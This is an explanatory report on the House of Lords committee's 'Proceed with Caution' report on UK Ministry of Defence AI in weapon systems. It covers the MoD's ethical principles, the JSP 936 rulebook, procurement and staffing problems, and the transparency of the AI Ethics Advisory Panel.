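# The House of Lords report "Proceed with Caution" on the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy, procurement and oversight

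## What had the Ministry of Defence promised on AI, and did the committee find that it had delivered?

A committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, published *Proceed with Caution: Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems* on 1 December 2023. Some of the report's 36 conclusions and recommendations deal with autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which can select and attack targets with little or no further human action, and with the law that should govern them. Many of the rest deal with the Ministry of Defence (MoD), the government department that runs the armed forces and buys their equipment. The committee asked whether the MoD had put its AI policies into practice, whether it could buy AI and employ people who understand it, and whether the public and Parliament could hold the department to account. The government replied in February 2024. Since then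 the MoD has issued a rulebook on AI, appointed senior officers to apply it and started planning to rewrite the policies the committee examined.

### The committee and its powers

The House of Lords set up the AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 31 January 2023, Computer Weekly reported. It was a special inquiry committee, which examines one subject and ceases to exist once it has reported. Its chair was Lord Lisvane, a former Clerk of the House of Commons who sits without a party. The other twelve members included a former defence secretary (Lord Browne of Ladyton), a former head of the armed forces (Lord Houghton of Richmond), a former defence minister (Lord Hamilton of Epsom) and the Bishop of Coventry. The committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023), an article by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones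 and military AI. Lisvane wrote during the inquiry that the witnesses were AI professionals, academics, international lawyers, retired officers and officials, and people from industry. James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, appeared with senior MoD colleagues at the thirteenth session, on 7 September 2023, according to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023).

A select committee cannot make the MoD adopt a recommendation, spend money or change a policy. It can question witnesses and request papers with the authority of the House, and ministers attend by convention. The government should reply to its report in writing within two months, and the House debates the report if it finds time. This committee no longer existed when the reply came, so it could not call the minister back to ask what he had done.

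### What the ministry promised in June 2022

The committee measured the MoD against two documents that the ministry had published on 15 June 2022. The *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) set the aim of becoming "the world's most effective, efficient, trusted and influential Defence organisation for our size" in AI. The ministry's four objectives were to become "AI ready", to adopt AI "at pace and scale", to strengthen the British companies and universities that supply defence with AI, and to shape how AI develops around the world. The British Army had not used AI on an operation until May 2021, when soldiers in Estonia tried out a machine-learning tool that processed data on terrain and surroundings to help them plan.

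On the day the Ministry of Defence published its AI strategy, a defence minister told Parliament that becoming "AI ready" meant transforming the culture of defence, as recorded in *Defence AI Strategy Launch* (2022) in Hansard, the official record of parliamentary proceedings. The ministry made more concrete promises in the strategy's executive summary. It would train its leaders, raise the skills of its workforce, create career paths for AI specialists, treat data as a strategic asset, and build a Defence AI Centre and the digital infrastructure for AI. The summary gives no dates or numbers for any of these, so outsiders had little to check progress against. The ministry also wrote that there was "no single overall owner for AI in Defence". A policy team called the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit and the new AI centre would share the job of keeping the effort coherent.

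The companion policy paper, the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), contains five ethical principles, which the ministry drew up over 18 months in consultation with more than 100 experts. They cover everything from office software to weapons:

- Human-centricity: assess how a system affects people, for good and ill, over its whole life. "People" here includes civilians and the targets of military action.
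- Responsibility: establish which humans answer for a system's outcomes and by what means they control it.
- Understanding: make sure that those who work with a system understand it and its outputs well enough for their role, and design the system so that they can.
- Bias and harm mitigation: act in advance against unintended bias and harm, including any that appears as a system learns or moves to a new use.
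- Reliability: demonstrate that a system is reliable, robust and secure.

The paper does not rule out AI in weapon systems, but it adds a further condition that any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". A person may supervise the weapon in real time, or only set the limits within which it then acts alone. The ministry gave the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where a defensive system may have to open fire faster than any human could react. It also said that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them.

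The government's data ethics centre, later renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, had helped to write the principles. On the day they were launched, it warned in *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) that principles alone were not enough. The ministry called implementation "critical" and promised that each of its main budget-holding organisations would have an accountable officer responsible for putting AI ethics into effect.

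### The verdict

Eighteen months later, the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee agreed with the aim of being ambitious, safe and responsible, but found in its summary, *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), that "aspiration has not lived up to reality", clearly meaning that reality had fallen short of the aspiration. Lord Lisvane softened this slightly to "not entirely lived up to reality" when he opened the Lords debate on the report in April 2024 (Hansard, 2024).

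The committee's reasons are spread across its 36 conclusions, which are all reprinted in the Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). The MoD had told the committee that transparency and challenge were central to its approach, but members had "not found this yet to be the case". The ministry published no figures for its spending on AI and had declined to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapon systems. Witnesses complained about how it bought equipment and about its weakness in software and data, on which AI depends. The committee also found "context-appropriate" human control hard to turn into policy, since the right amount of control varies with the system, the operator's training, and where and for how long the weapon is in use. Its complaint was that the ministry could not show how anyone would apply its five principles, which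 the official press notice, UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, said "must be translated into practical implementation". The committee did not allege in any of its conclusions that a particular system had broken those principles.

Two recommendations addressed that gap. Recommendation 26 asked the government to make explicit how it would implement at home both the five principles and the draft articles on autonomous weapons that the UK had co-sponsored in March 2023 at the UN expert group on the subject. Recommendation 27 asked for a plan for Britain to lead on standards for responsible military AI. These standards should cover an autonomous weapon "at every stage" of its life, from development onwards, and refer to the five principles.

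### "Mirrors the MOD's approach"

In a courteous response, the ministry welcomed a "thorough and thought-provoking analysis", said that it "entirely agrees" with recommendations 26 and 27, and closed by saying that the committee's overall message, proceed with caution, "mirrors the MOD's approach to AI adoption". Lord Lisvane gave the response "Two cheers so far" and welcomed, among other points, the commitment to give force to the ethical principles. In Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI*, critics said that the ministry had simply confirmed a course it had already chosen.

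The agreement is also less complete than it looks. On the principles, the Ministry of Defence pointed to a rulebook that it would "shortly publish". It said nothing about the draft articles under recommendation 26, and mentioned them elsewhere in the reply only as an example of British diplomacy, without explaining how they would apply in the UK. On leadership, it listed a summit in The Hague, a 16-nation partnership on defence AI and work on NATO's standards. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) objected that these were largely linked to programmes led by allies. That seems a little harsh, as the ministry reported a leading role in drafting NATO's AI strategy. Still, the ministry listed activities rather than providing the plan that the committee had asked for.

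Whether the MoD's approach mirrored the committee's depends on what caution means. In 2022 the ministry wrote that it would explore ambitious options "rather than filtering out ideas or concepts" at the design stage, and would rely on its processes to make the results safe, because limits fixed early would be arbitrary and soon out of date. This position is coherent, and some committee members sympathised with it. Lord Houghton, who declared advisory roles with three companies that have an interest in defence AI, asked the minister to assure him that undue caution would not hold back progress. But how cautious such a policy is depends on the processes behind it. In February 2024 the ministry had existing safety and legal regimes, but the rules written specifically for AI were still to come.

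### The rulebook: JSP 936

Those rules are JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). A JSP, or Joint Service Publication, is an internal rulebook that binds the whole department. The government had promised it for early 2024, but the public version is dated November 2024, 29 months after the principles. The committee deserves little credit for it, because an official named Chris Moore-Bick showed the ministry's ethics advisers a draft on implementing the principles in April 2023, months before the Lords reported, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023). The ministry blacked out the draft's title, but it was very probably an early version of JSP 936, since Moore-Bick described it as "an idealised end state" and the cover note to JSP 936 uses almost the same words.

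The rulebook applies to all MoD staff and covers every phase of a system's life, from the pre-concept stage to disposal. It excludes search engines, predictive text and low-risk office tools. It uses "must" for compulsory duties and "should" for good practice. Each principle now has compulsory duties attached.

| Principle | What teams must do under JSP 936 |
|---|---|
| Human-centricity | Identify everyone whom the system affects, including targets, and assess the impact on each group |
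| Responsibility | State, for each agreed use, where humans exercise control and who is accountable; look again if the use changes |
| Understanding | Work out how much each group that deals with the system needs to understand |
| Bias and harm mitigation | Analyse data, algorithms and models for unwanted bias; monitor and mitigate where harm may arise |
| Reliability | Define the operating conditions and performance targets, and show that the system meets the targets with a confidence that matches the risk of failure |

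Every project must also assess its ethical risks at the start and again when something material changes. The resulting score determines who must approve the project. A "critical" or "severe" risk goes to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers. A "major" risk goes to the central boards that approve military requirements and investments. For anything lower, approval stays within the organisation that runs the project. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, the organisation must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

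Each organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to ensure that all its AI work has proper assurance. Its executive board must also send the second permanent secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance, with evidence that an auditor could check. On paper, these requirements meet most of recommendation 26 and go some way towards the standards "at every stage" sought in recommendation 27.

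The rulebook leaves teams a lot of leeway, though. Its cover note calls the rules an "aiming point or ideal end state" and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will. Teams may also tailor the requirements where a given kind of AI makes compliance impossible, if they assess and manage the added risk. The risk score covers only the risk that remains after safeguards, so a team that trusts its own safeguards will give its project a lower score and need approval from someone less senior. This is ordinary practice in risk management, but it depends heavily on the scorers' judgement. The guidance on scoring was unfinished when the rulebook came out. The ministry had put interim versions on its internal network and left the full framework to a second part, which was still in preparation.

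### What the senior officers reported

Eleven months later, the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a summary of the senior officers' statements, gave the first public account of how this was working. Seventeen organisations had nominated an officer, from the Army, Navy and Air Force to the nuclear weapons establishment and the office that makes the Navy's charts. The nominations were a response to JSP 936, as the ministry says, but it had already promised an accountable officer for AI ethics in each main organisation in June 2022. The officers took up their posts only after November 2024, which strongly supports the committee's verdict.

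According to the report, more than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, most had a good understanding of where they were using AI, and several had added the new duties to their existing checks. The ministry was fairly candid about the remaining problems. It said its implementation of responsible AI was at "a formative stage". Turning high-level policy into guidance for particular uses remained "an ongoing task", contract terms were inconsistent, and every statement listed the shortage of qualified people as the biggest difficulty. In some organisations, technical experts were supporting the senior officer on top of their normal jobs.

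It is hard to judge from this how well the rules work. The Ministry of Defence concluded that "the level of governance matches the level of AI activity", but the report has no count of AI systems, no breakdown of risk scores and no figure for how many projects went up to the second permanent secretary or to ministers. It does not mention anyone refusing or withdrawing a system. The closing summary refers to "the report's recommendations", but the published text does not list them. The organisations also assessed themselves. The report does establish that the posts exist and that the annual statements have begun.

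### The refresh

By then the ministry had decided that the 2022 policy needed updating. On 3 December 2025 the head of the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit told the ethics advisers about "emerging thinking" on a new strategic approach to AI, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025). Since 2022, ChatGPT had appeared, and the Strategic Defence Review, a government-commissioned review published in 2025, had put AI and drones at the centre of military planning. The new policy would reaffirm the ethical principles and might cover resilience and responsibilities in more detail. The advisers wanted it to deal with AI agents and cyber security, weigh the ethical risks of not using AI, and give people practical ways to disagree with a machine's output. The principles had been published three and a half years earlier, and the advisers also asked for case studies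 showing how they had worked in practice.

The government's Defence Investment Plan of 2026 promised a "Defence Strategic Approach to AI" and two policy frameworks, on "Dependable AI" and "Responsible Use of AI", according to *DefTech and the DIP* by techUK, the technology industry's trade association. techUK had complained that defence still lacked a single recognised authority for AI assurance, a gap that goes back to the 2022 decision to have no overall owner. As of December 2026, it was unclear whether the ministry had issued any of the three documents. JSP 936 was also due for review by then, because the ministry had undertaken to review it at least every two years.

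In 2026 the Ministry of Defence published *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, which focused on speed. It called for an "urgent and decisive step change" and explained why the ministry had created a Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce. The taskforce has £100 million and reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, according to the ministry's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*. Ministers announced in *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* that it also has "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". These exemptions do not necessarily cover the ethical risk assessment in JSP 936, but they could if the ministry counts that assessment as a procedural control.

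The 2022 wording, "context-appropriate human involvement", may soon matter more than it did when the committee sat. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* cites a Financial Times headline from the summer of 2026 which reported that the UK military was looking at allowing lethal strikes without human approval. A headline is weak evidence of policy, but the 2022 wording would not obviously forbid such strikes, because a commander who sets a weapon's limits in advance already counts as involved.

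## Could the Ministry buy AI systems well and employ people who understand them?

JSP 936 binds the ministry's own staff, but private companies build much of the AI that those staff will use. How well the rules work for that AI therefore depends on what the ministry can write into its contracts and whether it employs people who can tell if suppliers have complied.

The ministry's buying system developed around vehicles, ships and aircraft. Officials write a long specification, a large company wins the contract, and years later it delivers a machine that changes only slowly. AI software keeps changing after delivery. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, told a House of Commons inquiry that a drone on the battlefield lasts only a few weeks before the enemy learns to defeat it, according to the Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025). The supplier may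 also hold the data that a model learned from, and the Lords committee warned that the ministry might then be unable to inspect it. When the supplier retrains the model for new conditions, the old test results no longer show that it works. The ministry accepted in its February 2024 reply that a retrained model needs testing again.

### One tool, two updates

Recommendation 29 of the Lords report asked for objectives set in advance and with clear criteria. To take an invented example, suppose the Army wants software that picks out enemy tanks in drone footage. If it orders only a tool that detects tanks, it will have no grounds for rejecting a poor one. It could instead require that, in daylight in northern Europe, the tool find at least 90 of every 100 tanks and mistake no more than one in every 100 civilian trucks for a tank.

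The tool finds 93 of every 100 tanks in acceptance tests, but only 70 when the Army uses it in a desert. Most of the supplier's training pictures showed tanks against dark green European countryside. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, then deputy commander of UK Strategic Command, described this skew to the committee. The ministry could have spotted it early if its contract had let it inspect the pictures. The problem is harder to notice once the tool is in service, because operators look at every false alarm but nobody sees the tanks the tool misses. Recommendation 29 calls for monitoring after deployment, which in this case means that people must go through a sample of the footage by eye and count the tanks.

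For the first update, the supplier adds synthetic data, here artificial pictures of tanks in sand and under camouflage, and retrains the model. The supplier's duty to do this work is called through-life support. If the contract leaves it out, the ministry has to negotiate a new price with the one company that can do it. The new version finds 91 of every 100 desert tanks, but in Europe it now mistakes four of every 100 civilian trucks for tanks, which a team that retested only in the desert would miss.

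The supplier adds more pictures of civilian vehicles, sends a second update and reports that it meets every target. The supplier and the project team now both want the tool back in use. An independent auditor would check that the test pictures were not also in the training data, that the version in the field is the one that passed, and that nobody has quietly relaxed the limit on trucks. If the tool is part of a weapon, the ministry's lawyers may also have to repeat the Article 36 review, which determines whether the armed forces can lawfully use a new weapon. The ministry said it would review a weapon again after an update that materially changed it.

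### "70%" and the halved contract time

Lord Lisvane opened the session of 7 September 2023 by reading out the Commons Defence Committee's criticisms of procurement. That committee had called the system "highly bureaucratic" and "far too ponderous", and said that safety got uneven attention and hardly anyone answered for failures. Lisvane, who had been its clerk for six years in the 1980s, found the criticisms extraordinarily familiar, according to the session transcript, *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (AI in Weapons Systems Committee, 2023).

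James Cartlidge, the procurement minister, focused his answer on speed. He said the average project had become a year shorter in the two years to December 2022, but the ministry had to move even faster or lose its advantage over its adversaries. It would accept a product that was, say, 70% of the way there and improve it in service rather than wait for a perfect one, an approach the ministry calls spiral development. Paul Lincoln, the second permanent secretary, gave time limits of five years for conventional platforms and three for software, with some exceptions. He also said that Commercial X, the ministry's unit for buying digital technology faster, had cut the average time to reach a contract from around 240 days to 120 and wanted to cut it much further.

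Spiral development suits AI better than the old method, and its speed can also make soldiers safer. If a ministry takes eight months to agree a contract change, soldiers are left with a faulty tool for that time. But whether an incomplete tool is good enough to use depends largely on which 30% is missing. A target-recognition tool that works only in daylight is a reasonable start, provided it can tell a tank from a truck. Three years is also slow by industry standards. Anduril and Palantir, two American defence technology companies, told the Commons inquiry that AI firms measured product timelines in months or even weeks.

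Lord Hamilton, the former defence minister, said that reformers in his day had told the ministry to set a requirement and keep to it, but the military had kept interfering. He feared that a running dialogue with small companies would add costs and delays in the same way. Cartlidge doubted this, but the worry is relevant to recommendation 29, because objectives fixed in advance seem to conflict with a product that keeps evolving. The ministry could avoid the conflict by fixing the results it wants and leaving the design open. Keith Dear, an expert who gave written evidence to the Commons inquiry, recommended that it "contract for outcomes" in this way. The limit on how many trucks the tank tool mistakes for tanks could then stay the same through any number of updates.

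Lincoln also said that the ministry brought AI into service with the same safety cases, trials and legal reviews as any other technology. This surprised Lord Clement-Jones, given how much the ministry had emphasised AI ethics. Cartlidge then agreed that AI in weaponry raised specific issues.

### The reply on procurement

The Lords committee reported "widespread concern" about the ministry's procurement, which it found all the more worrying because AI is harder to buy (conclusion 28). It asked the government to set up an independent committee of experienced executives to overhaul the system (recommendation 29). The executives would recommend how to specify objectives, monitor and enforce them after deployment, and provide regular independent audits. The Lords committee also said the government should require suppliers to provide effective through-life support.

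In reply, the Ministry of Defence agreed that it needed "significant change". It said it would move away from "waterfall" programmes, which settle everything at the start and then proceed stage by stage, and that Commercial X would reward staff for delivering quickly. It did not commit to the independent committee, but said it would "examine options" for adding outside expertise to its governance of AI, "potentially including an independent body as recommended". Its answer to recommendation 29 did not mention audits or through-life support.

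The ministry also said in its reply that its teams would look at ways to make suppliers disclose their models, data and training methods, and to provide for inspection. These measures may matter more than the independent committee would have, since an auditor without access to the data can only test what the tool does. But again the ministry promised only to examine options. JSP 936 later added internal checks, but the officers who oversee them work for the organisations that run the projects.

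### Half the pay

The ministry also needs people who can question what suppliers tell it. Baroness Doocey asked how its AI salaries compared with those in the private sector. Cartlidge said the ministry would never be able to compete, and Lincoln said a new framework for data and digital staff added about 10% to their pay. When Doocey asked what the 10% was a percentage of, Lincoln said that pay, depending on the role, "could be in the region of 50%, or less" of private-sector levels. Doocey also asked how many key people had left in the past three years. Lincoln did not have the figures with him but offered to write.

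In conclusion 30, the committee said that pay and ethical concerns were both barriers to recruitment. It said the government's insistence on ordinary civil service grades had left the ministry "hamstrung", and that this could not be allowed to continue. In recommendation 31, it said the government "must solve this problem" so that the ministry had enough qualified staff to work on AI and "to deliver demanding scrutiny of procurement offers". It suggested new pay scales or secondments from the private sector.

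The ministry did not promise new pay scales. It said it would explore "freedoms and flexibility" over recruitment and retention allowances, encourage more staff exchanges with industry and universities, and appoint someone to lead on AI talent and skills. It did not address the point about ethical concerns. Drone Wars UK made the fair point that the ministry has relatively little power over government pay, but the committee had addressed its recommendation to the whole government, and the government had replied.

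The ministry mainly argued that its mission made up for lower pay. Copinger-Symes called the mission "awesome" and said that people who worked on AI in banks would not claim to find their jobs fascinating every day, as people in defence intelligence did. Lord Triesman replied that every day in investment banking was exciting. Copinger-Symes expected many specialists to leave after five or seven years, but did not think this mattered, because they would take their skills to defence companies, the intelligence agencies or wider industry.

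Evidence to the Commons inquiry supports this argument to some extent. Witnesses agreed that a sense of purpose and interesting work partly compensate for lower pay, and Lincoln could point to data that no private employer can offer. But the obvious way to test the argument was with retention figures, which were missing. Other employers also have non-financial advantages. Toby Breckon, a professor of computer vision at Durham University, told the Commons inquiry that his postgraduates often took jobs in city-centre offices with flexible hours and the freedom to publish their research. Secrecy makes it harder to attract people to defence work, and many of the people who study or work on AI in Britain are foreign nationals, which can rule them out of sensitive projects. The mission itself deters people with ethical objections to military AI.

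Short careers are also a bigger problem for a buyer than Copinger-Symes acknowledged. When a specialist moves to a supplier after five years, the country may well gain, but the ministry loses the person who knew why it set a particular test, and it may later have to negotiate against them. The appeal of the mission explains why some good people join, but it gives no reason to think that enough of them stay to check suppliers' work over the life of a system.

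Lincoln gave MPs a much more favourable account of pay in March 2024. He said the framework now offered "the median private sector rate" and could add up to £18,000 a year for staff in three middle and senior grades. This is hard to reconcile with what he had told the Lords six months earlier, though the 10% may have been an average and the £18,000 a maximum, or the terms may have improved. The median for digital jobs in general is also probably well below what AI specialists can earn. Other witnesses to the same Commons inquiry said the ministry's salaries were well below the market rate.

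### The "say-do gap"

The Commons Defence Committee published the results of that inquiry on 10 January 2025. The committee left out ethics and lethal force, which the Lords had covered, and asked whether the ministry could develop and use AI. It reached a similar verdict to the Lords, finding a "say-do gap" between the ministry's speeches about AI and its behaviour. The 2022 strategy had the right aims but no clear action plan and no way to measure progress. Every main part of defence was supposed to respond to it within six months, but two and a half years later only the Army had published a full AI strategy. The ministry had also missed its target of having a cloud computing service for Secret data by the end of 2022. The head of the Defence AI Centre held one-star rank, the most junior for a general or equivalent officer, and some witnesses were unsure whether the centre had a physical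 home.

The Defence Committee heard that the ministry was a "very difficult" customer for small firms, wrote technical requirements in too much detail too early, and was good at experiments but poor at turning them into equipment for the forces. James Black of RAND Europe, a research institute, warned of lock-in, where a buyer depends so heavily on one supplier that it cannot easily switch. He suggested open designs, which let other companies' software plug in. Two companies were more positive about Commercial X. Palantir found it "less risk-averse" and "more agile", and Faculty AI, a British company, called it a "welcome innovation". Both sell to the ministry, so their evidence is more useful on how easy it is to deal with than on how well it checks what it buys.

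The Defence Committee also welcomed the Integrated Procurement Model of February 2024, which made spiral development the default for all equipment. It was less impressed by JSP 936, which it said gave detailed guidance on managing risk but made little mention of pace. While the Lords wanted criteria, audits and long-term duties on suppliers, MPs wanted a ministry that was "more comfortable with risk-taking", with simpler competitions and a fund to scale up successful prototypes. Their procurement recommendations did not include independent audits of AI in service.

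RAND Europe said that technical knowledge was concentrated in the ministry's research laboratory and AI centre, while project owners in the Army, Navy and Air Force held the power to buy. About forty senior leaders had taken a digital course that included a single session on AI. The ministry had appointed its lead on AI talent in June 2024, but was still working on the AI skills framework it had promised in 2022. The Defence Committee said it was hard to know what skills the ministry thought it needed, and asked the ministry to map the shortages.

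Cartlidge, by then in opposition, called the report excellent when MPs discussed it on 13 January, according to Hansard's *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence* (2025). The government's formal answer, the Defence Committee's *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025), came out on 4 April. The committee had asked for the action plan as part of the government's response to the Strategic Defence Review. The review didn't appear until two months later, so the ministry should be judged mainly on what it did after that.

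### New money and a new taskforce

The review made greater use of autonomy an immediate priority. On 17 June 2025 the Ministry of Defence (2025) told Parliament that it accepted the review's recommendations, including a protected investment fund for defence AI. The ministry also brought several buying organisations together under a National Armaments Director, Rupert Pearce, appointed in October 2025. The money came later, in the Defence Investment Plan of 30 June 2026, which Janes' *UK DIP 2026* (2026) called "long-delayed".

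The Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) allocated over £5 billion to autonomous systems over four years. Rozouvan reported in *UK to invest GBP5 billion for autonomous systems and directed energy weapons* that the £5 billion ministers announced in June 2025 was made up of £4 billion for autonomous systems and £1 billion for directed energy weapons such as lasers. Neither sum is a total for AI, since much of the money goes on vessels, vehicles and aircraft. According to the plan's foreword, 47 of the 49 major projects the government inherited in 2024 were late or over budget. A government has an incentive to make its inheritance look bad, but the figure suggests that the shorter average times Cartlidge cited in 2023 had not solved the problems of the larger programmes.

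Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Delivery) is an attempt to get round the old system. Ministers launched it on 10 June 2026 to work first on intelligence analysis, the electromagnetic environment, military planning and swarms of uncrewed systems. Its £100 million is part of the £200 million that the investment plan sets aside for the taskforce and Project FRONTIER. The plan calls the taskforce an "AI investment fund", so it is apparently what became of the fund the review recommended.

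At the launch, the Ministry of Defence did not say which financial and procedural controls it had lifted for the taskforce, but said the taskforce would still work within "strict policies and assurance processes". It also promised an AI Expert Advisory Group of technical, ethical and operational specialists, which is about the closest it has come to the independent body in recommendation 29. But the group's announced purpose is to support responsible use as the ministry expands its AI, not to overhaul procurement or audit systems.

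The taskforce may not even be fast. Companies can submit ideas through its "Industry Front Door", but the Ministry of Defence says that this is not a procurement process and that any contracts will go through the appropriate commercial channels. Founders and investors told the technology news site Sifted that slow procurement could still undermine the taskforce.

### The other half of recommendation 29

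In a letter to staff on the same day, the Ministry of Defence came closer to addressing the Lords' concerns. Its leaders said they would look to create a fast procurement model that avoids lock-in, and explore with the government's AI Security Institute how to evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task". They would also propose ways to retain staff and reduce dependence on contractors. All of this was still to be done, including the detailed action plans that MPs had asked for 17 months earlier. The secondments in the letter would send ministry staff to industry and universities, whereas the Lords had suggested bringing in private-sector experts.

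The same leaders wanted American help to get access to the most advanced US models. Relying on these models complicates through-life support, because an American company contracted to update a model for Britain must also obey its own government. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reported fears in Westminster of a "kill switch", with the US cutting off technology that British forces rely on. Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister since the taskforce's launch, signed an AI partnership with Ukraine in August 2026 and announced another with the US in September. The Ukrainian deal lets Britain train its military AI on battlefield data, which would ease the shortage of real images, though images from one European war would do little to improve the tank tool's performance in deserts.

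By December 2026 the ministry had a faster way to award contracts, a taskforce with its own money and a single organisation in charge of buying. These changes address the complaint that procurement was slow and cumbersome, at least in principle, and a ministry that can buy quickly can also replace a bad product quickly. They address much less of recommendation 29, which mostly concerned what happens after a contract is signed. The ministry had not announced a regular independent audit or a general requirement for through-life support, and its exemptions for the taskforce could weaken any existing checks.

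Cole and Wilkinson argued in October that without openness about how the forces introduce AI and safeguards such as mandatory testing, rapid investment could undermine the security it is meant to provide. The two updates to the tank tool suggest that testing has to keep pace with retraining, despite the objection that compulsory tests take time and Stringer's drones have only weeks. The ministry would need its own qualified people to test at that pace, but in 2025 all its senior officers for responsible AI reported a shortage of them.

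## How were outside experts and the public to be heard?

With more qualified staff, the ministry could judge whether its tank tool works, but not how many mistakes the British public would tolerate from it. The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee wanted the government to obtain public and parliamentary consent for military use of AI, which it called "democratic endorsement". Its summary named three elements: better public understanding of AI and autonomous weapons, a larger role for Parliament in decisions about them, and lasting public confidence in how Britain develops and uses them. According to the press notice from UK Parliament, the government must "seek, establish and retain" this support. A single consultation would therefore not be enough, because the government could later lose the public's confidence. The summary gives no test for when the government has obtained this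 endorsement.

The ministry did little to seek the public's views. It heard from outsiders mainly through its AI Ethics Advisory Panel, a group of invited experts and officials.

### By invitation only

The Ministry of Defence set up the panel in 2021, while it was drafting its ethical principles. Under terms of reference written by the ministry, the panel was to provide "expert advice, scrutiny and challenge" on principles, policies and frameworks for AI. It could not make decisions and had no formal place in the ministry's governance. The permanent secretary, the ministry's most senior civil servant, would chair the panel and also be responsible for advising ministers on AI ethics, so ministers would hear the outsiders' views through an official. Four other officials had seats by right. The panel would meet formally no more than once a quarter, and members would give it about two hours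 each quarter.

The ministry promised to publish the panel members' names and conflicts of interest but not the minutes, although anyone could request these under freedom of information law. Outside members could talk about defence AI in general terms but could not disclose what the panel had discussed. Privacy lets officials share unfinished drafts and experts be blunt about them, but it also meant that nobody outside could tell whether the ministry took the advice.

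In January 2024 the officials included two lieutenant generals and two directors general, according to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel members list* (2024). The nine outsiders included several academic ethicists, an engineer from the arms company BAE Systems, and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a campaign group that shares its name with the legal review of new weapons.

### "Where is the transparency?"

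In the spring of 2023 Lord Browne, the former defence secretary, questioned a panel member, Mariarosaria Taddeo of the Oxford Internet Institute. He asked how the ministry chose members, whether it had asked about their interests and whether it funded any of the academics, according to Drone Wars UK's *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee*. He had been unable to find any record of the panel's advice. The ministry had not published the panel's terms of reference, which would have answered some of his questions.

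Taddeo, whose research the ministry's own laboratory helps to fund, said the ministry should answer Browne's questions and that panel members raised transparency "whenever we meet". Meetings lasted an hour and a half, too short to "even scratch the surface" of many issues, and so far the panel had only commented on drafts. She called the panel a good step but wanted another board, "a panel with a stick", that could veto or review operations.

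Later that year Drone Wars UK obtained the terms of reference and the records of the first five meetings through a freedom of information request, and published them. The papers confirmed that members had repeatedly called for openness, and showed that in October 2021 the panel had considered whether an independent board should check the ministry's AI. In July 2022 one member said that principles "couldn't be seen as obstacles". Drone Wars UK responded that principles are pointless if they never get in the way of unethical conduct. The ministry had blacked out much of the discussion about implementing the principles, so the papers show more about what the panel discussed than about how much influence it had.

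Drone Wars UK also thought senior officials were losing interest, because the permanent secretary had chaired the first meeting but a more junior director general chaired the fifth. This was only partly right. The second permanent secretary chaired most of the later meetings whose chair is known, but the long gaps between meetings continued.

### Recommendations 32 and 33

The committee found that transparency and challenge were not yet central to the ministry's approach. It asked the government to publish the panel's terms of reference, membership, agendas and minutes, along with an annual transparency report (recommendation 32). It also asked the government to expand the panel's remit immediately, so that the panel could review how ethical principles worked in armed conflict and cover the development and use of AI in autonomous weapons (recommendation 33).

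The Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) accepted that "we have more to do" on openness, but described the UK as a leading nation in transparency about military AI. It promised to publish the terms, the membership and the minutes of six meetings "shortly", and to examine options for regular transparency reports.

The inquiry had probably influenced the ministry before the report came out. In November 2023 the ministry told the committee by letter that it was exploring whether to publish these documents, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minute* (2024). When the panel discussed the Lords report on 25 January 2024, it urged the ministry to publish as much as possible. The committee can therefore take more credit for the publication of the panel's minutes than for JSP 936, though it shares that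 credit with the panel's members and Drone Wars UK.

In response to recommendation 33, the Ministry of Defence said that both subjects were already within the panel's remit, which covered "the full span of principles, policies and frameworks". This is unconvincing, because those terms allowed the panel to discuss a policy on autonomous weapons, but the committee wanted it to review what happened when forces applied the principles in war. Taddeo had told the Lords that reviewing operations was outside the panel's remit. The ministry did say it was considering how far independent experts could look at sensitive military uses of AI, which would have been closer to what the committee wanted.

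### What the minutes reveal

The Ministry of Defence kept its main promise. Judging by the file identifiers on the government's website, it uploaded the panel's terms of reference on 19 April 2024, the day the Lords debated the report. The published terms still said that the minutes would not be published, but in February 2025 the panel's chair, Paul Lincoln, said the ministry would continue to publish them routinely. Publication has been slow. The minutes of the December 2025 meeting apparently went online at the end of March 2026. The ministry describes the panel's official page as offering terms of reference, membership and minutes, but does not mention an annual transparency report.

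The panel's minutes are useful but have gaps. The Ministry of Defence replaced whole lines of the published April 2023 minutes with asterisks. Later minutes are fuller but rarely identify who made a point, and because officials and outsiders sit on the panel together, readers often can't tell which group it came from. For example, the January 2024 minutes include a remark that "proceed with caution" mirrors the ministry's approach. The government's reply closed with the same message a month later. An independent expert may have volunteered the remark, or an official may have been repeating a line from the draft reply, which was already going through clearance.

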